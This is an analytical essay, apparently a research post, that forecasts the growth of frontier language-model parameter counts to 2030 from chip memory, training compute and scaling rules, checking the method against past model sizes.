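The jump to 240 trillion parameters in 2028 depends only partly on hardware. Training compute rises about 15-fold from Nesov's 2026 model to the 2028 one, which accounts for a factor of about four under the square-root rule. Most of the rest comes from assuming that only one parameter in thirty will be active, instead of one in eight, and that developers will have just 200 trillion tokens of distinct text. Nesov compensates for the shortage partly by repeating the available text and partly by making the model about twice as large. With enough distinct text, a model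 trained with the same compute would need about 110 trillion parameters.

Commenters on the post questioned the text estimate. One pointed out that nobody outside the laboratories knows how much data they have, since it may include images, video and code collected from users. Another cited evidence that the best ratio of tokens to parameters rises with compute, which would favour smaller models. Nesov replied that the experiments behind that finding used too little compute to settle the question.

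A one-year delay to Kyber would matter more. A customer who had to wait until 2029 for enough Kyber racks could not serve the planned 240-trillion-parameter model in 2028, because four Rubin racks can serve a model of at most 83 trillion parameters, about a third of that size, at Nesov's target speed.

The argument is also hard to test against past models. Developers rarely publish the sizes of their largest models, and Nesov infers many of these sizes from the hardware that was available, so those estimates can't count as evidence that size follows hardware.

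### Ways around the limit

The limit applies when each domain holds complete layers, so only the short message from one layer to the next travels over the slower links between domains. A developer can instead spread the experts of a single layer over many servers, as DeepSeek did with V3. V3's 671 billion parameters take 0.67 TB in FP8, slightly more than an 8-GPU H100 server holds.

Spreading the experts out sends data over the slower links at every layer, for every token. DeepSeek reduced this traffic by limiting each token to experts on at most four servers. Nesov accepts that wider arrangements are possible but doubts that they can keep the largest models fast and cheap, since these transfers cause a delay about twice per layer. Developers can exceed the memory of one domain, as DeepSeek did with V3, but V3 is small compared with the models in Nesov's forecast.

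Users may also tolerate slower answers. At 40 tokens a second instead of 80, the time allowed for a pass doubles to 75 milliseconds, and a model could span five GB200 racks instead of two. This would raise the limit from 27 trillion to about 69 trillion parameters. Whether a model is too large to serve therefore depends on the speed and price required, and a developer can sell a slow, expensive model to customers who need it.

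Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 8 doubles the number that fit in the same memory, but Nesov's limits already include this gain because they assume 4 bits. A developer who needs 8 bits for good answers has to halve those limits.

Google's chips are a bigger exception to forecasts based on Nvidia. Even the smallest pod Nesov considers, with 256 of Google's Ironwood TPUs, has 49 TB of HBM, over three times as much as a GB200 rack. It could hold about 25 trillion parameters in 8 bits with half its memory free. Larger pods can have up to 9,216 chips and about 1,800 TB, although each TPU links directly only to its neighbours, so data takes longer to travel between distant chips. This fits Nesov's general argument, but it means developers with access to TPUs can serve larger models earlier than Nvidia's roadmap suggests. Nesov expected Google and Anthropic to have this advantage in 2026,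 and Nvidia's customers to wait until late 2028 or 2029 for enough comparable racks.

### Cerebras and very fast memory

Cerebras makes each processor from an entire wafer of silicon. It comes close to removing the reading limit by keeping parameters in SRAM, memory built into the processor itself, which is extremely fast but takes up a lot of silicon. Gear Live's *Cerebras Built a Chip the Size of a Dinner Plate* (2026) describes the CS-4, announced in August 2026, as a rack with three wafers. Each wafer has only 44 GB, so the 2.8-trillion-parameter model would need at least 32 wafers, or 11 racks, before counting any caches.

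Cerebras advertises 43,000 TB a second of memory bandwidth, enough for a wafer to read all its memory in about a millionth of a second. At that rate, a line of 32 systems, which should be far too slow by Nesov's reasoning, can read the whole model in a tiny fraction of a millisecond, and other delays set the speed. SemiAnalysis notes that Cerebras claims 2,000 times Rubin's bandwidth but at most 30 times a GPU's speed for each user.

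Cerebras' *Ultrafast Frontier Inference* (2026) explains that most communication stays within a wafer, and mainly the results passed between layers travel between wafers. This works for a large model. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* reports that the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 981 tokens a second on Kimi K2.6, a mixture of experts with a trillion parameters. That was 6.7 times as fast as the next-fastest cloud service using GPUs.

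Cerebras says that its next system, the CS-5, due in 2027, will support models with more than 50 trillion parameters at interactive speeds. In 4 bits, those parameters would take up 25 TB, the memory of nearly 570 of today's wafers. The company hasn't shown such a model running, and its claim doesn't include a cost. The planned CS-6 would stack denser memory on the wafer, which Cerebras says would shrink the systems needed to about a tenth of the size. For now, Cerebras is good evidence that the limit in Nesov's table applies to GPUs and not to all hardware, but much weaker evidence that serving models with tens of trillions of parameters will soon be cheap.

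### Moving data during training

Training can also run into limits on moving data, though at a much larger scale. The steps of a run have to happen in order, so each one must be short for the run to finish on time. Suppose a developer trains on 420 trillion tokens in 90 days, with 42 million tokens in each step. That makes 10 million steps of about 0.78 seconds. If the model has 150 layers, and each step goes through them once forwards and once backwards, that leaves 2.6 milliseconds per layer each way. Every exchange of data between chips has a minimum delay, however many chips share the arithmetic.

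*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph, 2024) predicts that, for three-month training runs, moving data starts to reduce utilisation significantly above about 10²⁸ FLOP, and that runs above about 10³¹ FLOP are infeasible even at low utilisation. Both limits rise if developers can process more text in each step or use models with fewer, wider layers. Processing more text per step helps only up to a point, because much of the added text gives the same information about how to correct the parameters.

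The first limit is 20 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4, and at fivefold growth a year the largest runs would reach it around mid-2027. Nesov forecasts 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for a 2028 model and 2.2 × 10²⁹ for a 2031 one, with 40% utilisation throughout. Keeping utilisation at 40% assumes that engineers will find ways to avoid the slowdown that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph predict.

Very sparse models could make normal utilisation harder to reach. With one parameter in thirty active, Nesov's 2028 model would be 96.7% sparse, just past the level at which Sarkar and colleagues' four servers ran out of time. A large cluster of 72-GPU racks should perform better, but a forecast that combines extreme sparsity with normal utilisation is optimistic.

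### The memory shortage

Chipmakers apparently couldn't buy as much memory in 2026 as they had planned to use, though all these limits on serving are based on the planned amounts. Nvidia originally announced 1 TB for Rubin Ultra, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* describes designs with as little as 192 GB, some of which use an older generation of HBM.

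If a Kyber rack had 144 packages with 192 GB each, it would hold about 28 TB, only twice as much as a GB200 rack. Nesov's limit for 2028 would fall from 442 trillion parameters to about 110 trillion with four racks in line. Smaller stacks take less time to read, so a model could perhaps span more racks, which would recover part of the loss.

The original design of the Kyber rack, with 110 TB of memory and a power draw of 600 kilowatts, had almost twice as much memory per kilowatt as a GB200 rack, which draws about 140 kilowatts. Filling a datacentre of fixed power with these racks would therefore take nearly twice as much HBM as filling it with GB200 racks. Since memory per dollar has grown by only 9% a year, Nvidia may find it more profitable to divide the same supply among more chips with less memory each. Total computing speed would then keep growing, while the largest model that fits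 in a rack would hardly grow.

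## Checking the forecast against real models

A forecaster can test the method on the past by starting from GPT-3 in 2020 and comparing the model sizes implied by the growth of chips and training compute with the sizes of the models developers later built. The main difficulty is that OpenAI stopped publishing its models' sizes in 2023 and several rivals also keep theirs secret, so the table records where each size comes from. "Disclosed" means the developer published it, and "executive" means the head of the company stated it in public. An estimate or a rumour could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

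| Model | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 117 million | 117 million | Disclosed |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | Disclosed |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 175 billion | Disclosed |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.8 trillion | Unknown | Rumoured |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 200 billion | Unknown | Estimated |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | about 400 billion | Unknown | Estimated |
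| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion | Disclosed |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | Disclosed |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3 trillion | Unknown | Executive |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 3 trillion | Unknown | Executive |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 33 billion | Disclosed |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 675 billion | 41 billion | Disclosed |
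| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | Disclosed |
| Grok 4.5 | Mid-2026 | 1.5 trillion | Unknown | Executive |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Disclosed |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | Disclosed |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | Perhaps 2 trillion | Unknown | Inferred from an executive's remark |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1 trillion | about 49 billion | Disclosed |
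| Grok 5 | Unreleased in mid-November 2026 | 6 trillion | Unknown | Executive |

Total parameter counts grew greatly until 2020, fell in 2023 and 2024, and have grown again since 2025. Active parameter counts have not followed the same pattern. Kimi K3 has 16 times as many parameters as GPT-3, but it uses only 104 billion of them for each token, fewer than GPT-3 does.

### 2018 to 2020: more chips, bigger models

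Erdil (2024) writes in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* that model size grew 1,000-fold in the two years from GPT-1 to GPT-3. The actual ratio is closer to 1,500. Chips following the long-run FP16 trend would have become only 2.6 times as fast over the same period.

Most of the difference came from using more chips. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on eight GPUs for about a month, or roughly 240 chip-days. GPT-3 took 10,000 V100s and 14.8 days, which is 148,000 chip-days, about 600 times as many. OpenAI could not repeat that 600-fold increase, because it would have required 6 million chips.

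Growth in model size had already slowed by the time of GPT-4. If the rumoured figure of 1.8 trillion parameters is right, GPT-4 was ten times the size of GPT-3, which came out two years and nine months earlier. That means size grew by a factor of 2.3 a year, compared with almost 40 a year from GPT-1 to GPT-3.

### 2023 and 2024: leading models shrink

Erdil calculates that if the trend from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had continued, models would have had close to 10 trillion parameters by December 2024. The exact figure from the trend is about 8 trillion. Erdil instead estimated that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's best model at the time, had around 400 billion.

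Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had hinted at this in April 2023. According to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*, he compared the race for more parameters to the old race for higher clock speeds, which had reached a dead end.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published the sizes of their models, so Erdil estimated them from speed and price. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second and charged $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo, the version between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, ran at 55 tokens a second at most and cost $30, while the original GPT-4 cost $60. A larger model is slower and more expensive to run, so GPT-4o was probably much smaller than GPT-4.

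Erdil used an Epoch AI model of serving costs to estimate the speed and price at which H200 GPUs, valued at $3 an hour each, could serve GPT-4 or a scaled-down version of it. At $10 per million tokens, an H200 must generate 300,000 tokens an hour, or 83 a second across all its users, to cover that $3. At $60 per million, 14 a second is enough.

Memory bandwidth also suggests a small model. An 8-GPU H200 server takes about 30 milliseconds to read its 1.1 TB of memory. At 4 bits each, 1.8 trillion parameters take up 0.9 TB. Reading them all takes about 24 milliseconds, which limits each user to roughly 41 tokens a second unless the model predicts several tokens at a time. Reading 200 billion parameters takes less than 3 milliseconds.

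Erdil concluded that GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's size, but warned that this could be off by a factor of two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated about 60 tokens a second and cost $15 per million output tokens. A very efficient set-up might have served even the original GPT-4 at that speed and price, but without any profit. Erdil assumed that Anthropic charged well above its costs, and so guessed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 400 billion parameters.

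The method is less reliable when models differ in design. Erdil's hypothetical models are smaller copies of GPT-4, but a model that activates a smaller share of its parameters could have more of them at the same price. Kimi K3, for example, costs $15 per million output tokens, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in 2024, but has seven times the parameters that Erdil estimated for Sonnet. Newer hardware probably also explains part of that gap.

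Models whose sizes are public provide better evidence of the shrinkage. Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, both scored higher than the original GPT-4 on a combined index of test scores. Whatever the true size of GPT-4o, developers no longer needed a trillion parameters to match GPT-4.

### Why developers made them smaller

The first of the four causes Erdil names is demand. After ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, far more people wanted to use these models than their developers had expected, and serving them became a large part of the cost. That favours overtraining. The main versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 both have 70 billion parameters, but Meta overtrained Llama 3 more. Erdil also thinks OpenAI and Anthropic probably distilled GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from larger models.

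Another cause was the switch from Kaplan's scaling rule to Hoffmann's, which gives smaller models for the same compute. The switch is a better explanation for why GPT-3's dense successors stopped growing than for why models shrank after GPT-4. Hoffmann and colleagues published their rule a year before GPT-4 came out, so OpenAI may already have taken it into account.

Reasoning models gave developers another reason to keep models small. If a model writes ten hidden tokens of reasoning for every token the user sees, generating tokens at the user's reading speed is too slow, and a smaller model generates them faster. The fourth cause is synthetic data, which is training text written by another model. Generating it takes compute, so a developer can use more compute per training token without making the model larger.

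Chip speed is not among these causes. If it followed its long-run trend, it rose about 2.3-fold between the release of GPT-4 and December 2024, while leading models shrank to between a ninth and a quarter of GPT-4's size. Any formula in which faster chips always mean larger models would wrongly predict that models grew over this period.

### Growth resumes in 2025

Erdil did not expect models to keep shrinking, because developers could switch to Hoffmann's rule only once and demand was unlikely to jump so suddenly again. Cheaper computing also favours larger models in the long run, which gain more than small ones when the budget for each answer rises.

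The clearest evidence of renewed growth comes from Chinese developers. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025, and its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), gives 1 trillion total and 32 billion active parameters. Alibaba passed a trillion two months later with a preview of Qwen 3 Max, according to Chang's *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (2026). DeepSeek followed in April 2026.

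Kimi K3 is the largest model in the table with a disclosed size. Moonshot's product site, Kimi (2026), lists 2.8 trillion parameters and 896 experts, of which the model uses 16 at a time, but gives no active parameter count. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on how models access earlier text, puts that count at 104 billion. Multiplying 2.8 trillion by 16/896 gives only 50 billion because it doesn't fully count the parts of the model outside those experts, which every token also passes through.

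The launch post also supports the argument that model size follows the memory in a group of linked chips. Moonshot stores K3's parameters mainly in a 4-bit format and recommends running the model on systems with at least 64 linked accelerators. That is far more than an 8-GPU server has, but fewer than the 72 GPUs in an Nvidia rack.

Alibaba (2026) lists Qwen3.8-Max at 2.4 trillion total parameters and 95 billion active. DeepSeek lists the preview of V4 Pro at 1.6 trillion total and 49 billion active. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* notes that DeepSeek's documentation for the August release gives a total of 1.7 trillion.

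The French company Mistral's models are growing more slowly. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) gives Mistral Large 3 675 billion total parameters, with 41 billion active. Its successor, Mistral Large 4, has a trillion parameters, according to Tech.eu's *Mistral unveils le Chonk* (2026), and about 49 billion of them are active.

| Developer | Models compared | Months between them | Growth in total parameters | Growth in active parameters |
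|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 and K3 | 12 | 2.7 times | 3.2 times |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 Max preview and Qwen3.8-Max | 11 | up to 2.4 times | Unknown |
| DeepSeek | V3 and V4 Pro | 16 | 2.4 times | 1.3 times |
| Mistral | Large 3 and Large 4 | 10 | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |

DeepSeek and Mistral enlarged their models mainly by adding parameters that most tokens never use. Moonshot increased both total and active parameters. In the Chinese flagships of 2026, only one parameter in 25 to 33 is active. Nesov assumed one in eight for 2026 and didn't expect one in thirty until 2028, so the active share has fallen faster than forecast.

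There is much less evidence about the sizes of the strongest American models. Moonshot itself says that K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither developer has published its model's size. Chang writes that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable are thought to have trillions of parameters, but does not say who made the estimate. The table leaves out Elon Musk's figures for Anthropic's models because they are a competitor's unconfirmed claims.

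A shortage of chips may have delayed the return to larger models in the United States. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the size that would have continued OpenAI's earlier trend, would have needed at least 200,000 of them and probably more. Using perhaps half of its GPUs for three months would have left OpenAI too few for customers and experiments. Training models to reason also offered similar gains for far less compute. Josh You didn't expect a pretraining run of that size until 2027.

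### Musk's figures for Grok

The figures for the sizes of xAI's models come from Musk's public remarks. In November 2025, he told investors that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 and Grok 4, and would launch in early 2026 (IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*). Grok 5 had still not come out a year later. On 10 November 2026, Musk predicted that it would overtake Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within "2 or 3 months", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026).

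Meanwhile, xAI seems to have gone back to a smaller model. Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla* reports that Grok 4.5 is based on a 1.5-trillion-parameter model, half the size Musk gave for Grok 4. If both figures are right, a leading developer shrank its flagship while its Chinese rivals were more than doubling the size of theirs.

The figure for Grok 4.6 is less certain. The Russian article *Она точно лучше Grok 4.5 и может обойти Kimi* reports that shortly after K3's launch, Musk said xAI was about to finish the first stage of training a 2-trillion-parameter model. He did not call it Grok 4.6. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) dates the release of Grok 4.6 to 12 August, so the timing roughly fits, although it would have left only a few weeks for post-training.

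### Omdia's 5% a year

The research firm Omdia found almost no growth in the same years. In spring 2026 it reported that the parameter counts of frontier models had risen by only about 5% a year since 2021, after growing more than 100-fold between 2019 and 2021. Electronic Specifier's *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* does not name the models used to calculate the 5% figure, and the choice of models could easily explain the slow growth.

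Google had built very large sparse models by early 2021. GShard, a translation model, had more than 600 billion total parameters in 2020, according to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026). Switch Transformer, a research model from January 2021, had 1.6 trillion. If that size grew 5% a year, it would reach about 2 trillion in early 2026, between DeepSeek V4 Pro and the figure Musk gave for Grok 4.

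Starting from a dense model gives a very different rate. The largest well-known dense model of 2021, built by Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion parameters, and growth from that model to DeepSeek V4 Pro is about 28% a year. The end point also matters, because Omdia published before K3 and Qwen3.8-Max came out.

| Starting model | Growth in total parameters to Kimi K3 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
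| GPT-3, 2020 | 16 times | 57% |
| Switch Transformer, 2021 | 1.75 times | 11% |
| GPT-4, 2023 (rumoured size) | 1.6 times | 14% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 (estimated size) | 7 times | 156% |

Omdia analyst Alexander Harrowell links much of the slowdown to agents, AI systems that use software tools. Agents get part of their performance from cheap CPU work instead of more GPU computing. They may affect model size now, but they can't explain why growth slowed in 2021, well before they were common.

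### A forecast made from 2020

The table shows the model sizes a forecaster could have predicted in May 2020 if they had known how fast chips and training compute would grow. It starts from GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and applies three rules, with chip speed growing 62.3% a year and compute growing 5-fold a year. Sizes are in trillions of parameters.

| | March 2023 | June 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
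| Size grows as fast as chip speed | 0.7 | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Size grows as the square root of chip speed | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Size grows as the square root of training compute | 1.7 | 4.6 | 24 |
| Actual total size | 1.8 (GPT-4, rumoured) | 0.2–0.4 (estimated) | 2.8 (Kimi K3) |

The first rule comes close for 2026, but this is mostly luck. Its forecast was far too low for GPT-4 and at least three times too high for the models of 2024. The rule also has no basis in scaling laws, which imply that the size of a dense model should grow with the square root of training compute. And it doesn't predict the number of active parameters, which was lower in K3 than in GPT-3.

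The compute rule predicted GPT-4's size well, but its prediction for 2026 was more than ten times too high. The 2026 comparison is a little unfair because the 5-fold trend describes the largest training runs, whose developers mostly keep model sizes secret. Kimi K3 may have used much less compute than those runs.

A fairer test uses each model's own training compute, *C*. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the best dense size is √(*C*/120) parameters. For the sparse models below, *C* is six times the active parameters times the training tokens. Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on more than 32 trillion. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion.

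| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Size under the rule | Actual active size | Actual total size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 51 billion | 175 billion | 175 billion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 560 billion | 405 billion | 405 billion |
| Kimi K2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 160 billion | 33 billion | 1.04 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | at least 9.4 × 10²⁴ | 280 billion | 49 billion | 1.6 trillion |

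The rule works reasonably well for Llama, a dense model that came after Hoffmann's paper. For the two sparse models, it gives a size about five times the active parameter count and a sixth of the total count. Both had far more than 20 training tokens per active parameter, about 480 for K2 and 650 for V4 Pro.

Mistral Large 4 allows a test that starts from the chips. Mistral trained it on 3,800 Grace Blackwell GPUs, according to Gerke, in *Large 4*. If each has a peak of 2,500 TFLOPS and the run lasted 90 days at 40% utilisation, the total is

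3,800 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

and the rule gives about 500 billion parameters. The actual model has twice that in total and a tenth of it active. The assumed run may be too long, because with 49 billion active parameters it would have covered 100 trillion tokens. But a shorter run would only lower the forecast and widen the gap to the model's total size.

### How earlier forecasts did

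In his 2023 talk, Dally also said that language models were growing tenfold a year. This was a fair description of the past, since growth from GPT-1 to GPT-4 averaged about 7.6 times a year, but it failed badly as a forecast. Tenfold annual growth from GPT-4 in 2023 would have produced models with 1,800 trillion parameters in 2026, more than 600 times as many as K3 has. The average depended heavily on the two years before GPT-3, when OpenAI was moving from a handful of GPUs to thousands. Faster chips contributed little to that growth, so continued progress in chips could not sustain it.

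Even at the slower growth rate from GPT-3 to GPT-4, leading models would have reached about 10 trillion parameters by the end of 2024. That is about 25 times the size of the largest leading models on Erdil's estimates. Erdil used the extrapolation to illustrate that the trend had broken, not to make a prediction. Such extrapolations wrongly assume that developers keep choosing size for the same reasons. In 2024, developers had more compute, but also many more users to serve.

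In one of his own two forecasts, Erdil gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models, which he expected in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. Grok 3 has more, if Musk's figure is right. OpenAI has not published a size for GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. Kimi K2 and Mistral Large 3 are smaller than GPT-4, though Erdil was probably thinking of the leading American models. The forecast remains unresolved, but 80% now looks somewhat too confident for 2025. Like a forecast from chip speed, it depended on how developers would divide their compute, and in 2025 they put much more of it into reasoning.

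He also gave a 60% chance that sizes would grow less than tenfold in the three years after that generation's release. If the three years start with Grok 3, which had 3 trillion parameters in February 2025, models have to stay below 30 trillion until early 2028 for the forecast to hold. Grok 5 would be well below that limit at 6 trillion. But if the three years start with Kimi K2 and growth continues at the rate from K2 to K3, models will be about 20 times larger by the end.

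Erdil's reasoning was mainly about price. He estimated that existing hardware could already serve a model 50 times the size of GPT-4, with around 100 trillion parameters, at 10 to 20 tokens a second and $3,000 per million tokens. That is close to the cost of hiring a person for the same task. He guessed that most customers would do better with a model of 1 to 10 trillion parameters that spends longer on each problem, although he called this speculation. Every 2026 model in the table falls within that range.

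## Making a projection to 2030

A projection needs a starting model with a known release date and a reasonably well-known training compute. Grok 4 is probably the best candidate, with an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a release in July 2025, five years before mid-2030. The compute estimate could be off by a factor of two, but model size scales with the square root of compute, so the size would be off by a factor of only about 1.4.

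The calculation then takes three steps:

compute in 2030 = 5 × 10²⁶ × growth over five years

active parameters = √(compute / (6 × tokens per active parameter))

total parameters = active parameters × ratio of total to active

The projection uses 60 tokens per active parameter and eight total parameters per active parameter for a mixture of experts, and 20 tokens per parameter for a dense model, in which every parameter is active.

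### Four cases

In two of the cases, the developer keeps the number of chips, their utilisation and the length of the run at 2025 levels, so only chip speed changes. One case assumes that chip speed follows Moore's law and grows 41% a year. The other assumes that it follows the FP16 trend for Nvidia's datacentre GPUs and grows 62.3% a year.

Another case assumes that training compute keeps growing 5-fold a year. The slowdown case assumes the same growth until July 2027, then 2.5-fold a year. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, and a developer's training compute slows to roughly that pace once the developer can no longer take a larger share of the world's chips.

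With the GPU trend, for example, chips become 1.623⁵ = 11.3 times as fast, which gives 5.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Dividing by 360 and taking the square root gives 4.0 trillion active parameters, or 32 trillion in total. Sizes in the table are in trillions of parameters.

| Case | Compute in mid-2030 (FLOP) | Best dense size | Mixture of experts, active | Mixture of experts, total | Total that memory allows |
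|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law rate, chip numbers fixed | 2.8 × 10²⁷ | 4.9 | 2.8 | 22 | 22 |
| GPU trend, chip numbers fixed | 5.6 × 10²⁷ | 6.9 | 4.0 | 32 | 32 |
| Compute grows 5-fold a year | 1.6 × 10³⁰ | 114 | 66 | 530 | 220 |
| Slowdown after mid-2027 | 2.0 × 10²⁹ | 40 | 23 | 190 | 190 |

Replacing Moore's law with the measured GPU trend makes the projected model 1.4 times larger. Replacing the GPU trend with 5-fold growth in compute makes it almost 17 times larger, mainly because of more chips and longer training runs.

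These totals are probably too high. For Grok 4, the method gives 9.4 trillion total parameters, about three times the figure Musk has stated. Scaling up Musk's figure by the same growth factor would give about 60 trillion in the slowdown case instead of 190 trillion. The two cases with the most compute also go well past 10²⁸ FLOP, where Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect data movement to start reducing utilisation.

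### The memory limit in 2030

The limit of 220 trillion parameters applies to every case because it depends on the racks a developer can buy, not on its training compute. It assumes that parameters are 4-bit, that a model is spread over four of Nvidia's Kyber racks with 55 TB of memory each, and that enough of these racks are available by 2030.

Kyber may not arrive in time. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) notes that without Kyber, the largest group of linked Rubin Ultra chips in 2027 might be no bigger than the current 72-GPU rack. If Nvidia never built a larger group, and memory per rack stayed the same, the limit would remain at the 83 trillion parameters that four Rubin racks can serve.

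The limit on model size could also be much higher. Nvidia has announced a multi-rack system for Feynman called NVL1152, according to Patel and colleagues. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates that, from 2029, systems of eight linked Feynman racks would raise the limit to about 1,700 trillion parameters.

Nvidia has already lowered one of the inputs to this projection. TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the company cut the listed memory bandwidth of a Rubin GPU from 22 to 19.2 TB a second. A rack now needs 14.8 milliseconds instead of 13.1 to read its 20.7 TB of memory. At Nesov's target speed, there is still time to read four racks in sequence, so the limit stays at 83 trillion parameters.

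AMD's rival Helios rack has 31 TB of memory and reads 1,670 TB a second, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect*. By the same formula, a model could span three Helios racks and have about 93 trillion parameters.

Price might limit model size before memory does. A comment under *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates that a 2028 model with 7.9 trillion active parameters might cost $33 per million input tokens on Rubin hardware. At the same cost per operation, a model from the GPU-trend case would cost about $17 and one from the 5-fold case about $275. The estimate is rough because it starts from a guess about the size of one of Anthropic's models.

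### Which input matters most

The next table starts from the slowdown case, with 190 trillion total parameters, and changes one input at a time. The alternative values come from ranges that researchers have measured or proposed.

| Input | Value used | Alternative | Total parameters (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute growth after July 2027 | 2.5 times a year | 1.4 or 5 times | 78 or 530 |
| Ratio of total to active parameters | 8 | 30 | 700 |
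| Scaling exponent from 2025 onwards | 0.50 | 0.46 or 0.66 | 150 or 480 |
| Tokens per active parameter | 60 | 480, as in Kimi K2 | 66 |
| Distinct text | No shortage | 200 trillion tokens | 490 |
| Memory per rack, four racks in line | 55 TB | 20.7 TB | 83 (limit on serving) |
| Starting model | Grok 4 | Llama 3.1 405B | 115 |
| Share of compute used for pretraining | All | Half | 130 |

The projection is most sensitive to growth in compute. Changing the growth rate for only the last three years changes the result by a factor of almost seven, and the Moore's law and 5-fold cases differ by a factor of 23.

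The next input is the ratio of total to active parameters. Changing it alone doesn't affect active parameters, so two forecasters can agree on the training run and still differ fourfold on the model's total size. The ratio probably can't rise indefinitely. *Token economics* (2026) cites research in which a model with 64 experts and 370 million active parameters performed about as well as a dense model with 1.3 billion. Using 64 times as many experts thus reduced active parameters by less than a factor of four, and the extra experts take up memory needed for users' caches.

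Some of these changes cancel out. A model with 30 total parameters for every active one and 480 tokens per active parameter would have about 250 trillion parameters, not far from the original 190 trillion. But only 8 trillion would be active, instead of 23 trillion, so a forecast that is close on total parameters can still be wrong by a factor of three about the compute needed to run the model.

The row for text follows a rule from *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*: when text is short, the developer repeats it and enlarges the model by the same factor. At 60 tokens per active parameter, the slowdown case needs 1,400 trillion tokens, seven times the 200 trillion that Nesov thinks developers will have. The developer would therefore repeat the text √7 ≈ 2.6 times and make the model 2.6 times larger, which is too large for the assumed Kyber racks to run at the target speed.

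Memory doesn't limit model size in the two cases with a fixed number of chips, because those models fit even on Rubin racks. In the 5-fold case, memory determines whether a developer can serve a model with 83 trillion, 220 trillion or the full 530 trillion parameters.

### The case for continued growth

The most detailed argument that compute can keep growing is Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, from 2024. Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing 4-fold a year by estimating the largest run that each possible bottleneck would allow. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP will probably be feasible by the end of the decade. The slowdown case leads to a run of almost the same size, even though compute grows only 3.3-fold a year on average, because Epoch AI started from the smaller training runs of 2024.

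| Bottleneck | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site of 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power spread over US sites, 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays in moving data between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The first constraint to consider is power. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 27 megawatts, and a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 5,000 times as large. Epoch AI expected chips to become 4 times as energy-efficient, FP8 to double that gain, and runs to last 3 times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts.

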